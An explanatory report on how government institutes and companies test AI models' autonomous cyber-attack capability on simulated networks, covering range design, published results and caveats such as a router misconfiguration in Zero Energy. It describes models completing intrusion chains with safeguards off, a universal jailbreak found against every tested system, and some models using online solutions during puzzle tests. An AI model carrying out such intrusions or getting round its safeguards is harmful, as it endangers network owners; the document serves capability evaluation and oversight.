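# Independent verification of AI cyber-attack capability with standardised cyber ranges

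## What a cyber range tests and what an outside evaluator verifies

A cyber range is a simulated computer network, with its own machines, services and user accounts, on which people practise or test attacks and defences. Security staff have long trained on such networks. More recently, government institutes and private companies have begun putting AI models into them to find out whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion without human help, from gaining access to achieving the attacker's final objective.

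They do this because AI developers make claims about intrusions that nobody outside the company can easily check. Some of these claims are reassuring. Google DeepMind researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and concluded that it could not carry out an attack from end to end (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*). Others are closer to warnings. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety policy, which includes novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. In both cases the company making the claim also held the model and ran the tests.

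A cyber range lets someone other than the developer check a model's attack capability directly. The evaluator builds a network, gives the model a starting point and an objective, and observes whether the model reaches the objective.

A few organisations did most of the work described below. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, often gets access to models before their launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing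 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its July 2026 cyber assessment carries the older name. Irregular, a private company, tests the offensive skills of models, and its *FrontierCyber* does so on real systems such as databases and mobile devices. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, compares AI agents with human attackers, as in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Developers also have their own teams, which see a model before anyone else but work for the company that hopes to sell it.

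### The stages of an intrusion

As an example, an invented company designs industrial pumps. It has a public website, a few hundred office computers, some servers for email and accounts, and a separate research network that holds the pump designs an attacker wants.

The attacker begins with reconnaissance, learning what the company exposes to the outside world. The attacker then gains first access by taking control of one machine, quite likely an office computer of no value in itself, and makes that access stable enough to work from. An ordinary employee's account does not open the research servers, so the attacker has to obtain other people's credentials, gain higher privileges and move to other machines, usually several times over. Only after this can the attacker reach the objective, whether that is a copy of the designs or administrative control of the research network.

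Security specialists call this ordered series of stages an attack chain, and they divide it in different ways. Rodriguez and colleagues use a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin with seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, also lists seven, but three of them (credential access, privilege escalation and lateral movement) fall between the first foothold and the objective. The Lockheed Martin model has no separate stage for that part of the attack.

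The difference matters when reading a range result, because many ranges mostly test the middle stretch. AISI's early ranges started with the attacker already inside, so a model that "completed the range" had completed the part of the pump company intrusion that starts at the office computer.

### From puzzles to ranges

Before ranges, evaluators relied largely on capture-the-flag tasks, isolated hacking puzzles that security enthusiasts also solve in competitions. The puzzle-setter hides a short string of text, the flag, on a server with a weakness. The player finds the weakness, exploits it to reach the flag and submits the string. Grading takes no judgement because a program can compare the two strings. Where people have already competed on a puzzle, their solving times serve as a human baseline.

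Solutions to public puzzles end up online, though, because players like to publish them. CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, reviewed model transcripts on Cybench, a set of 40 such puzzles. It found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used an online solution to solve a task, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. These cases were few, and an evaluator can prevent them by using new puzzles or cutting off internet access.

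The deeper problem is the form of the puzzles. In his February 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem described the typical task as a handful of small Linux machines on a flat network, where every machine can connect directly to every other. There are few false trails, little need for patient exploration, and no monitoring. The setup also implies that the server has a weakness, which is a large part of what an attacker at the pump company would have to find out.

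Test results support his view. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model scored 73 percent on expert-level puzzles but finished AISI's 32-step corporate range, The Last Ones, in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes an earlier range with nine flags in sequence. Models were getting better at the easiest of the first three flags but still mostly failed at the other two. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* also reports that models that do well on single tasks commonly fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that puzzle-style tests underestimate operational risk, but these failures seem to suggest the opposite, since a model that can solve single tasks but not complete the full sequence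 is less dangerous than its puzzle score implies.

A model's puzzle score is a poor guide, in either direction, to its chance of finishing an attack chain, so the chain has to be tested directly. Suppose a range has 32 steps and a model passes each with the same probability p, independently of the rest, so that it finishes with probability p³². At 95 percent per step, it would finish about 19 runs in 100. At 73 percent, the expert-puzzle score, it would finish roughly one in 24,000. Mythos Preview finished 3 in 10, which on this assumption corresponds to about 96 percent per step. Evidently the steps of that range were easier than expert puzzles or the model could retry what had failed, and probably both.

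AISI moved to ranges in stages. Ghanem recalled that in 2023 most evaluations consisted of graded questions and answers. AISI often had only a short window with an unreleased model, so from early on it favoured tests that a program could run and grade. It first commissioned its own puzzles, reasoning that it knew better than a competition organiser which risks it wanted to model, and later adapted public ones. By the time of the talk, it was shifting most of its commissioning from puzzles to ranges.

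It had looked for ready-made ranges and found few suitable ones. Many were built to train people and led the trainee towards one particular weakness. Others dated from the early 2020s and suited older AI systems. Ranges assembled automatically by software tend to lack the coherence of a real network, where a document on one machine may reveal the layout of a distant part. Ghanem guessed that the people able to build a good range were mostly busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably a good thing.

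AISI therefore built its own ranges, running many virtual machines on powerful physical servers. Its engineers could then mix operating systems, wall off parts of the network and install monitoring. They also no longer had to rely on a hidden string to tell whether an attack had worked, because they could check whether the attacker had caused a real effect, such as getting data out. Ghanem said he would probably want to check a model's ability to avoid detection first. In April 2026, however, AISI still described its ranges as lacking active defenders, with no penalty for actions that would set off an alert.

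### The four parts of a claim that someone can check

The claim "This model can hack a company" is too vague to be true or false. To test it, an outsider needs to know which model, which network, under what conditions, and what result counts as success. AISI's December 2026 announcement about its Zero Energy range specifies all four. The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says the network imitated a company doing sensitive research and had no planted attack path, meaning the builders had not deliberately included a route to the objective. The model worked with its safeguards off and no security team watching. Success meant gaining administrative control of the research part of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the model succeeded in all 12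 runs.

The claim can become false if any part of it changes. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did not solve the range in any attempt. The network matters just as much. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The word "hardened" probably covers two quite different sets of targets, in which case the results don't contradict each other and neither is much evidence about the other.

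Conditions are the easiest part to get wrong, even for the people running the test. AISI meant the models to start outside Zero Energy's protected systems, but a configuration error gave them more access, so they began from "a position of assumed compromise", as the researchers put it in a quote reported by Mathur. Results also depend on the effort put into the test. AISI once spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working), and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the text allowance that an unoptimised one used.

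A single finished run shows that a model can do something, but not how often. Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, completed a range when AISI and CAISI tested it for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed rightly noted that the model could finish the path under test conditions, but that its reliability against corporate networks remained unknown. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated networks, calls for a record of which parts of the work an agent can and cannot do, in addition to a final success rate.

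It is harder to show that a model cannot carry out an attack than to show that it can. DeepMind's verdict on Gemini 2.0 Flash is specific about the model, but it is based on 50 separate challenges rather than an attempt to take over a whole network. The model solved 12 of them and none of the 12 hardest, and Rodriguez and colleagues count 209 successes in 1,270 attempts. Scores that low leave little reason to doubt the conclusion, but it is still an inference from isolated challenges to a full attack chain. Even a failed run on a cyber range would have shown only that the model did not get through with that scaffold and that amount of computation.

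### Capability and the released product

Evaluators usually switch off a model's cyber safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitors that keep a released model from helping with attacks. AISI did so for the Astra models, and NIST records that the safeguards were also off for the American closed models in the Kimi K3 comparison. Such tests measure capability, meaning what the model can do without these safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that its results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, for instance in public deployment.

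Evaluators test models without safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot buy, mainly because safeguards fail. AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. The answers it obtained that way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. A model's capability without safeguards is therefore roughly what an attacker gets after a jailbreak. Safeguards on open-weight models such as Kimi K3 offer hardly any protection, because anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the trained-in refusals.

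Safeguards also change independently of capability, so they need a separate test. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured this large improvement itself, on its own test set, and a range run with the safeguards off can neither confirm nor refute it. AISI found almost no relation between capability and safeguard strength across the systems in one public competition (R² = 0.097), so evaluators can't assume that a more capable model is better protected.

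The risk from a released product also depends on the attacker and the target. A real attacker has to get into the network first, then avoid or outpace its defenders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

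In a range the model usually works alone, but a real attacker could steer it. Help Net Security points out that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help such an attacker. Measuring that takes experiments with human participants, like those that Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The researchers want regulators to require developers to report how much help their models give.

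## Ranges with a planted attack path: The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built its earlier ranges around a planted attack path, so the builders know the path before any model starts and can check a model's result against it. These networks are also easier to attack than many real ones because there is always a way through. AISI has published results for two such ranges. The Last Ones imitates a corporate network, and Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs machinery in a factory or power plant.

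### How engineers build the route

To turn the pump company into a range, an evaluator's engineers would start with the layout. They might put the office computers, servers and research machines in separate subnets (sections of the network) and restrict the connections between them, so that an attacker on an office computer cannot contact the research machines directly. If every machine could reach every other, a model could skip the intermediate steps of the intrusion. *AgentCyberRange*, from Fudan University, restricts connections in its ranges for this reason. The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

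The engineers then place the weaknesses in sequence, so that each one gives the attacker what they need for the next. At the pump company, an office computer might hold an employee's login for a file server, and the file server might hold what an attacker needs to become an administrator of the research network. Nobody can finish if the sequence has a gap, while an accidental shortcut would let a model finish without completing most of the steps.

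The weaknesses are usually based on those found in real systems. AISI uses common ones, such as unpatched software and reused credentials, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card (a safety report that accompanies a launch). The security company SpecterOps helped AISI to design and build its ranges. In *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, SpecterOps says that its scenarios use attack paths from its work for real clients, and calls them its "greatest hits". These paths are a good source of realistic weaknesses, but they include only attacks that worked, so they leave out any client network where SpecterOps staff found no way through.

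Next, the engineers divide the route into steps and decide what counts as evidence that a model has passed each one. Besides the 32 steps of The Last Ones, AISI's chart marks nine larger milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The number of steps is partly subjective, since another team could divide the same route into 15 steps or 60.

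Someone then has to show that a human can complete the range. Otherwise a model might fail because of a broken server, and the evaluator would record the failure as a lack of skill. SpecterOps advertises "known completion paths" and comparisons with human completion rates. AISI gives an expert time of about 20 hours for The Last Ones, but this is an estimate, not a measured time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on over a third of its shorter, self-contained tasks and used expert estimates, which could be too high or too low, for the rest. The 20-hour figure is therefore precise enough to distinguish a job of days from a job of minutes, but not to support a claim that a model is twice as fast as an expert.

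Finally, every run has to begin from the same state. A model changes any server it takes over, so reusing that server would give the next run a head start. *AgentCyberRange* uses software that gives each run its own copy of the network, checks that the target is ready and clears everything away afterwards. The software also records why a run ended, so researchers can tell whether a model ran out of time or lost its connection because of a fault in the test equipment.

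### What a known route gives a verifier, and what it costs

A planted attack path mainly helps evaluators interpret a model's failures. The Last Ones contains a route, so a failed run means that the model did not complete it under those conditions. Without a planted path, the evaluator may not know whether the model missed a route or there was none to find.

Counting the marked steps each model completes also makes it possible to compare models that never finish. Before April 2026, every model had a completion rate of zero on The Last Ones, so a verifier with only that number would have seen no progress. The step counts showed that some models got halfway and others hardly started.

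Every run starts from an identical state, so evaluators can repeat the test, and doing so is fairly cheap once the range exists. AISI put the cost of one long run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85, so ten runs cost about $850. A second evaluator with access to the range and the model could afford to repeat the whole test.

The price for this is the guaranteed way in. NIST lists the "intentional attack path" among the differences between The Last Ones and real environments, along with the absence of defenders. A completion rate on such a range is a conditional probability. For an attack on a real company, the chance of success is roughly

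P(success) = P(a usable route exists) × P(the model completes it, given that it exists).

The range measures only the last factor. If a model finishes 6 runs in 10, and one company in five has a route of similar difficulty, the model would succeed at about 12 companies in 100. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the range's operators cannot supply the true one. The range could also understate the model's chance of success, because a large, neglected network may contain dozens of routes where the range has one.

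Persistence is also more useful when a route is guaranteed to exist. A model is always right to keep searching The Last Ones because it has a planted attack path, but an attacker at the pump company might spend a week on a server with no usable weakness.

A written answer can also leave out valid solutions. While testing websites for *AgentCyberRange*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown weakness in a widely used program. The weakness was not on the researchers' list, so they had to confirm it by hand, and they acknowledge that their automatic checks may miss valid alternative routes. The same problem would arise if a model left a range's planted path and still reached the objective, because the step count would no longer describe what the model had done.

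### Results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In The Last Ones, the model starts without login details and has to reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Cooling Tower has 7 steps.

The table gives the published results in order. A checkpoint is one saved version of a model, and a developer can go on training after saving it.

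| Published | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 runs, mean 16 steps | not reported | AISI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 runs, mean 22 steps | not completed | AISI |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 runs | not completed | OpenAI |
| 30 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 runs | not completed | The Decoder |
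| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs | AISI |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs | not reported | AISI |
| July to August 2026 | Two closed models, not named | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 runs | not reported | NIST |

Mythos Preview completed a mean of 22 steps over ten runs. Three runs reached step 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finishes 3 runs in 10 would complete only about 12 steps on average in the runs it fails. Mythos Preview got further than that, which suggests that the early steps are easier, although seven failed runs are weak evidence. The 96 percent success rate per step calculated earlier assumes equally hard steps, so it should not be applied to any particular step.

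The older models had fewer long runs. AISI gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 ten runs each, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Opus 4.5 had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had none beyond 10 million. AISI found that models kept making progress as the budget grew, up to the largest it tried, so part of the gap between old and new models at the low end of the chart could come from the difference in token budget.

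Cooling Tower shows why step counts from different ranges can't be compared. It has fewer than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, yet no model completed it until a month after the longer range was first completed. Despite the range's industrial name, early attempts by GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-type systems that come before the industrial ones. AISI rightly said that this did not necessarily mean a model was bad at attacking industrial systems, since it had hardly had the chance to try.

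Any range with a single line of steps has this problem, because one hard step hides how well the model can do the later ones. The obvious remedy is to start some extra runs after the hard step, and SpecterOps says its customers can test specific obstacles separately. Such runs would not count as end-to-end completions, but AISI would have learned from them in April whether the industrial part was also hard for the model or easy.

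The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview then completed both parts of Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. It also completed The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier checkpoint, although with ten runs each, chance could have affected the results considerably. Both checkpoints carry the same product name, so a verifier who had recorded only "Mythos Preview" would have two contradictory findings about Cooling Tower. According to The Decoder, Anthropic gave its partners the newer checkpoint, so the first published result described a weaker model than the one in use.

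By the summer, completing The Last Ones was no longer unusual. NIST counted four publicly released closed models (those with private weights) that had done it, and reported a mean of 28.5 steps for the most cyber-capable American models. GLM-5.2, whose weights are downloadable, reached step 11 on average. AISI noted that it had kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to that point and then stalled. The step count doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long task. Distinguishing between the two requires reading the transcripts or separately testing the step where it stopped.

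### The changing score of GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 appears three times in the table with three different scores. OpenAI's system card gives 1 completed run in 10. AISI's report a week later gives 2 in 10, which is also the figure in The Decoder and in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's post in May gives 3 in 10. That post attributes Mythos Preview's new score to a newer checkpoint but does not explain the change for GPT-5.5.

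The total stayed at ten, so AISI cannot just have added runs to the original ten. It must have run a new set, replaced some of the old runs or changed how it scored them.

A change of checkpoint is quite plausible. OpenAI had given AISI two checkpoints, one representing the launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests. GPT-5.5's score on expert-level puzzles also changed from 66.7 to 71.4 percent in the week between the first two reports, while the older GPT-5.4 stayed at 52.4 percent. If AISI had altered the puzzles or the grading, GPT-5.4's score would probably have moved too. New runs of GPT-5.5, perhaps on the other checkpoint, would better explain the change.

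The Decoder's description of AISI's May chart labels OpenAI's curve "GPT-5.5-Cyber", a separate version of the model, while AISI itself writes only "GPT-5.5". This is weak evidence, but if the label is right, the third score belongs to a different model from the first. The published accounts do not settle the matter, so anyone who cites a completion rate for GPT-5.5 should give its date and source. The three scores are close enough that chance alone could explain the differences, so the disagreement barely affects the conclusion that GPT-5.5 could sometimes finish the range. It affects the model's ranking against the first Mythos Preview more, because GPT-5.5 is clearly behind in one report and level in another.

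### Decoys, hints and branching routes

The Last Ones fits 32 steps into about 20 machines, which leaves little room for machines that are useless to an attacker. The eight ranges in *AgentCyberRange* contain 156 internal machines, of which only 43 are on an attack chain and the other 113 are decoys. This makes the search more realistic, because most of the few hundred office computers at the pump company would also be useless to an intruder.

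Six security specialists, each with more than five years of experience, helped build the benchmark. Each range has between 15 and 23 machines. Some machines restart during a run, so a model loses its access unless it has set up a way to keep it. A simulated defender in some ranges reacts to suspicious activity. A separate part of the benchmark covers first access through websites, with 110 weaknesses in 15 real web applications. Of these weaknesses, 18 were unknown to the public when the researchers found them, 56 were already public, and the researchers added the other 36.

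The researchers tested six AI systems, each a model combined with a scaffold. Four models ran in their own developer's scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, which have no scaffold of their own, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. In the network ranges, each system received only the address of the entry point and had 500 actions and two hours to take over as many machines as possible. GPT-5.5 did best with 31.7 percent, averaged over three attempts. On the websites, it found 16.1 percent of the weaknesses.

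The 31.7 percent is not comparable with the 3 in 10 from The Last Ones, because AISI counts runs that reach the end of the chain, while *AgentCyberRange* counts the targets a system has taken over, by checking for evidence on each machine. A system could therefore score 31.7 percent without finishing any range. The published percentages fit a total of 41 targets (13 out of 41 is 31.7 percent), close to the number of machines on the chains. In some ranges the best systems took over nearly everything, and in others they got no further than the entry point.

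The safeguards also differ. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 runs, so the researchers evidently tested a version with at least some of its safeguards working. They left those runs out of its score. OpenAI, by contrast, gave AISI a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less.

The systems spent much of their effort on decoy machines with no usable weakness. Their failure on a planted four-stage path was more revealing. They took over an internal company wiki, which a human attacker would probably consider a very valuable find, but did not search it thoroughly for the information that led to the next server. An agent designed especially for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) failed at the same point.

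*AgentCyberRange* can also show where a system fails by giving it hints. At the lowest level, the system is told only where to start. The next level adds a map of the network, and the highest adds the specific weaknesses and other clues. The map made little difference for several systems. With the full hints, GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.7 to 46.3 percent, so finding the weaknesses was part of its difficulty. But it still missed more than half of the targets, so using the weaknesses and linking them together must have been hard too. AISI's step counts for GLM-5.2 could not separate these causes of failure.

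Irregular's CyScenarioBench departs further from a single attack path by using attack trees, diagrams in which several routes lead up to an objective at the top. Each point on a route lists the conditions the attacker must already have met. In a tree for the pump company, one branch might reach the research network through an administrator's account and another through the backup server. A model that gets stuck on the first can go back and try the second.

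Irregular builds these trees from real incidents. Its staff work out which decisions the attackers made and what limited them, draw the tree, and build a new environment around it. Some environments include simulated employees, who differ in how alert they are to deception. Irregular tests models on a single task, on one branch of the tree, and on the full campaign with all its branches. Comparing results across these levels can show whether a model lacks a particular skill or has the skills but chooses badly between routes. The evaluators also record dead ends and wrong turns, which a linear sequence of steps doesn't include.

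Branches make the final score harder to interpret. If a model has an independent 30 percent chance of success on each of two routes, it succeeds in 51 percent of runs when it has time to try both, but in only 30 percent when it has time for one. The completion rate therefore depends on the number of routes and the time allowed as well as on skill, and two scenarios with the same objective may differ widely in difficulty. Irregular acknowledges that it still measures errors over long runs only coarsely. Its description of the method is a working draft with no model scores, so the case for branching scenarios over linear ones rests on design arguments, and no published comparison yet supports it.

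### Open and secret ranges

The Fudan team has put its ranges and the software for running them online, while Irregular keeps its scenarios private. Whether to publish matters more for a range with a planted path than for most tests, because a leaked path reveals the whole solution.

An open range is well suited to verification. Anyone with the computers and access to a model can repeat the test, including researchers outside the few government institutes, and a sceptic can inspect the network for shortcuts, broken servers or faulty checks. If The Last Ones had been open, other people could have run GPT-5.5 on it and perhaps clarified the three scores.

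But an open range becomes a less reliable test over time. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model trained after the range's release may have seen its layout, its weaknesses or an account of the solution. A model with internet access may also look these up during a run, as CAISI found with public puzzles. The risk is greater when builders reuse old material. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes ten cyber ranges, several taken from public collections such as VulnHub and GitHub, so some of its challenges were available to every developer before the benchmark existed.

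The hints in *AgentCyberRange* give a rough idea of how much such knowledge helps. Full hints raised GPT-5.5's score by about half in the network ranges and doubled it on the websites, from 16.1 to 33.0 percent. A memorised solution would probably help more, since the hints name the weaknesses but don't list every action. On these figures, a leak could easily raise an older model's score to the level of a newer one.

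Irregular prevents most of this by building its scenarios from scratch, without using published puzzles, and keeping them secret. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the evaluator that the range was as difficult as claimed, that the scoring was fair, and that the range worked properly during the test.

Even a secret range may be partly exposed. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls or has arranged, so what the model sees during a test may pass through the developer's systems unless the evaluator has agreed otherwise. SpecterOps also offers its ranges to AI companies as well as to government agencies. A developer could therefore practise on networks by the same designers without seeing The Last Ones, and its models might pick up the designers' habits. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be worth asking about, because AISI's range could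 become familiar to models even if it stays secret.

Knowing the answer should seldom make a model worse, so a failure on an open range remains fairly good evidence that the model cannot follow that route under the test conditions. A success on an open range becomes weaker evidence over time, because it gets harder to tell whether the model worked out the attack or remembered it. Success on a secret range is better evidence that a new model can complete an attack chain, provided that a second body can inspect the range. AISI and CAISI came close to this arrangement when they tested Kimi K3 together on The Last Ones.

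An evaluator can combine the two by publishing the software, the scoring rules and a few sample ranges, then building new ranges to the same design for the tests that matter. If a model does much better on the published samples than on the new ranges, and the two sets are equally hard for people, it has probably seen the answers. Showing that they are equally hard takes many hours of work by human experts.

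## Ranges with no planted attack path: Zero Energy and FrontierCyber

The models that finished The Last Ones showed that they could find and use weaknesses that the builders had planted and, as AISI put it in July, "arranged into sequential attack chains". A well-secured company network has no such chain that the company knows of, so an attacker has to find something its engineers missed.

Evaluators therefore began testing models on targets with no planted attack path. AISI built a series of harder ranges after April 2026, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses the same approach with individual pieces of real software and hardware.

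### Finding a planted weakness and finding a new one

In the planted version of the pump company, an office computer holds a login for the file server. The engineers put it there because real intruders often find such logins, and a model trained on many accounts of intrusions has learned to look for them. If the engineers remove the login and every other planted weakness, the model has to analyse how the services work and look for a case their designers did not foresee.

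An attack path that a model finds on a range with no planted path could be new in two senses. The model might combine ordinary features and settings in a way that nobody at the company had considered, which affects that company and others with a similar setup. Or it might find a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about (a zero-day), which affects everyone who runs the software. A model can also discover something new on a range with a planted path, as GPT-5.5 did in *AgentCyberRange*, but it can finish such a range without doing so.

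When a range has no planted attack path, evaluators have no list of steps with which to compare models that never finish. They can still record that a model took over its first machine, but they can't say how much of the attack remains.

Failures also become much harder to interpret, because there may be no route at all. Suppose the evaluator starts with a probability r that a route exists, and the model would complete an existing route in a fraction q of its runs. After n failed runs,

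P(no route) = (1 − r) / (1 − r + r(1 − q)ⁿ).

When r is one half and n is ten, ten failures raise the probability that there is no route from 50 to 97 percent if the model would complete an existing route in 30 percent of runs. If it would do so in only 2 percent of runs, they raise it only to 55 percent. The evaluator doesn't know this completion rate, q, and so can't tell from ten failures whether the network is secure or the model is weak.

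One successful attack shows that a route exists through that version of the network. Other models' failures on the same version then provide some evidence about their ability. If the engineers later change the network, it is again uncertain whether a route exists.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a custom range, with SpecterOps. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* also offers dozens of ready-made scenarios.

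The fictional research company has three administrative domains for corporate systems, network management, and research and development, each with its own accounts and administrators. If the pump company worked this way, an intruder who took over an office administrator's account would still have no authority over the machines that hold the pump designs.

Help Net Security lists some of the other protections. Employees use single sign-on. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, which keeps powerful credentials off the ordinary office computers where an intruder would probably look first. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that monitors each machine for malicious activity) runs automatically.

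The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design. It found no complete route to the objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary for this. If the summary is right, the review is some evidence that the attack route was not obvious to specialists. It does not provide a human baseline, because reviewing a design is a different task from attacking a running network for two days. AISI estimated how long an expert would need to complete The Last Ones, but nobody can make that estimate here without a known route.

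Each model started on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login details. AISI switched off internet access, so the models couldn't look anything up. AISI told them the objective but gave no hints.

The objective was to recover a stored secret belonging to the administrator account of the research domain, which would give control of the Windows systems there. A model succeeded by submitting the correct value, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The secret resembles the flag in a hacking puzzle, except that it exists because the network needs it to function. A program can check the submitted value without knowing which route the model took, and a range with no planted path has to be scored by a method like this.

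AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### Results and costs

| Model | Successful runs | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
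| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI excluded the run, which is reasonable if the fault was indeed unrelated to the model's actions.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Many headlines said the model had needed five hours, but the median run took almost three times as long as the fastest. The costs cover model usage at OpenAI's public prices and exclude the range and the people who ran it.

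Constantin dates the GPT-6.2 Astra tests to 10–13 November, before OpenAI released the model. Half of the model's 12 runs lasted at least 15.4 hours and none lasted less than 5.3, so together they took more than 120 hours. Four days have only 96 hours, so AISI must have run more than one copy of the range at once. Running identical copies in parallel lets an evaluator collect a dozen long runs in the short time it has with an unreleased model, but any mistake in the original range is repeated in every copy.

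The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. In April, AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million per run on The Last Ones. The comparison is rough because different developers' models divide text into tokens differently. Still, a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on the harder range would probably have fitted within the April limit, so the newer model evidently did more with a similar amount of text.

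AISI also reports that both Astra models behaved in ways it had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of operating systems and cryptography. This suggests that the models did more than go through a list of familiar weaknesses. The account rests on AISI's own reading of the transcripts, so a second evaluator would have to read them to confirm it.

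The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret because Help Net Security's account of the technical report omits the number of attempts and the token budget, both of which matter. For example, a model with a true completion rate of 20 percent would fail 12 runs in a row about 7 percent of the time, but three in a row about half the time.

A time limit could matter even more. At least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs took 42.6 hours or longer. If AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, those six would have counted as failures, and GPT-6 Astra would have looked much closer to Sol. Sol's failure would also be weaker evidence of a sudden jump between models if Sol had fewer runs or a smaller budget than the others.

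Sol's failure is easier to interpret because the Astra successes show that the network had an attack path.

### The router error

The configuration error in Zero Energy was in a router. AISI had meant the models to take over the company's externally exposed machines and then work inwards, but the error let them reach protected internal services and the domain controllers directly from their starting machine. They still had no login details. AISI's own review had missed the error, according to Diario TI.

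The result supports the claim that an attacker who can already reach the pump company's internal servers, but has no employee's password, could use either Astra model to gain administrative control of the research domain without human help. This is still a serious finding, because three separate domains, encrypted traffic and a dedicated administration workstation did not stop either model in any finished run.

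The models never had to get past the exposed machines, so the runs do not show whether the models can break into such a company from outside. The runs also do not show whether the barriers between the outer and inner parts of the network would have held if the router had worked as intended.

The Astra models also started from a different position than a typical intruder who has just gained a foothold. Such an intruder often controls an employee's computer and can act as that employee, but may be unable to reach the research servers from there. The models could reach the servers but could not act as any user. It is therefore unclear whether their start was easier or harder than a typical intruder's.

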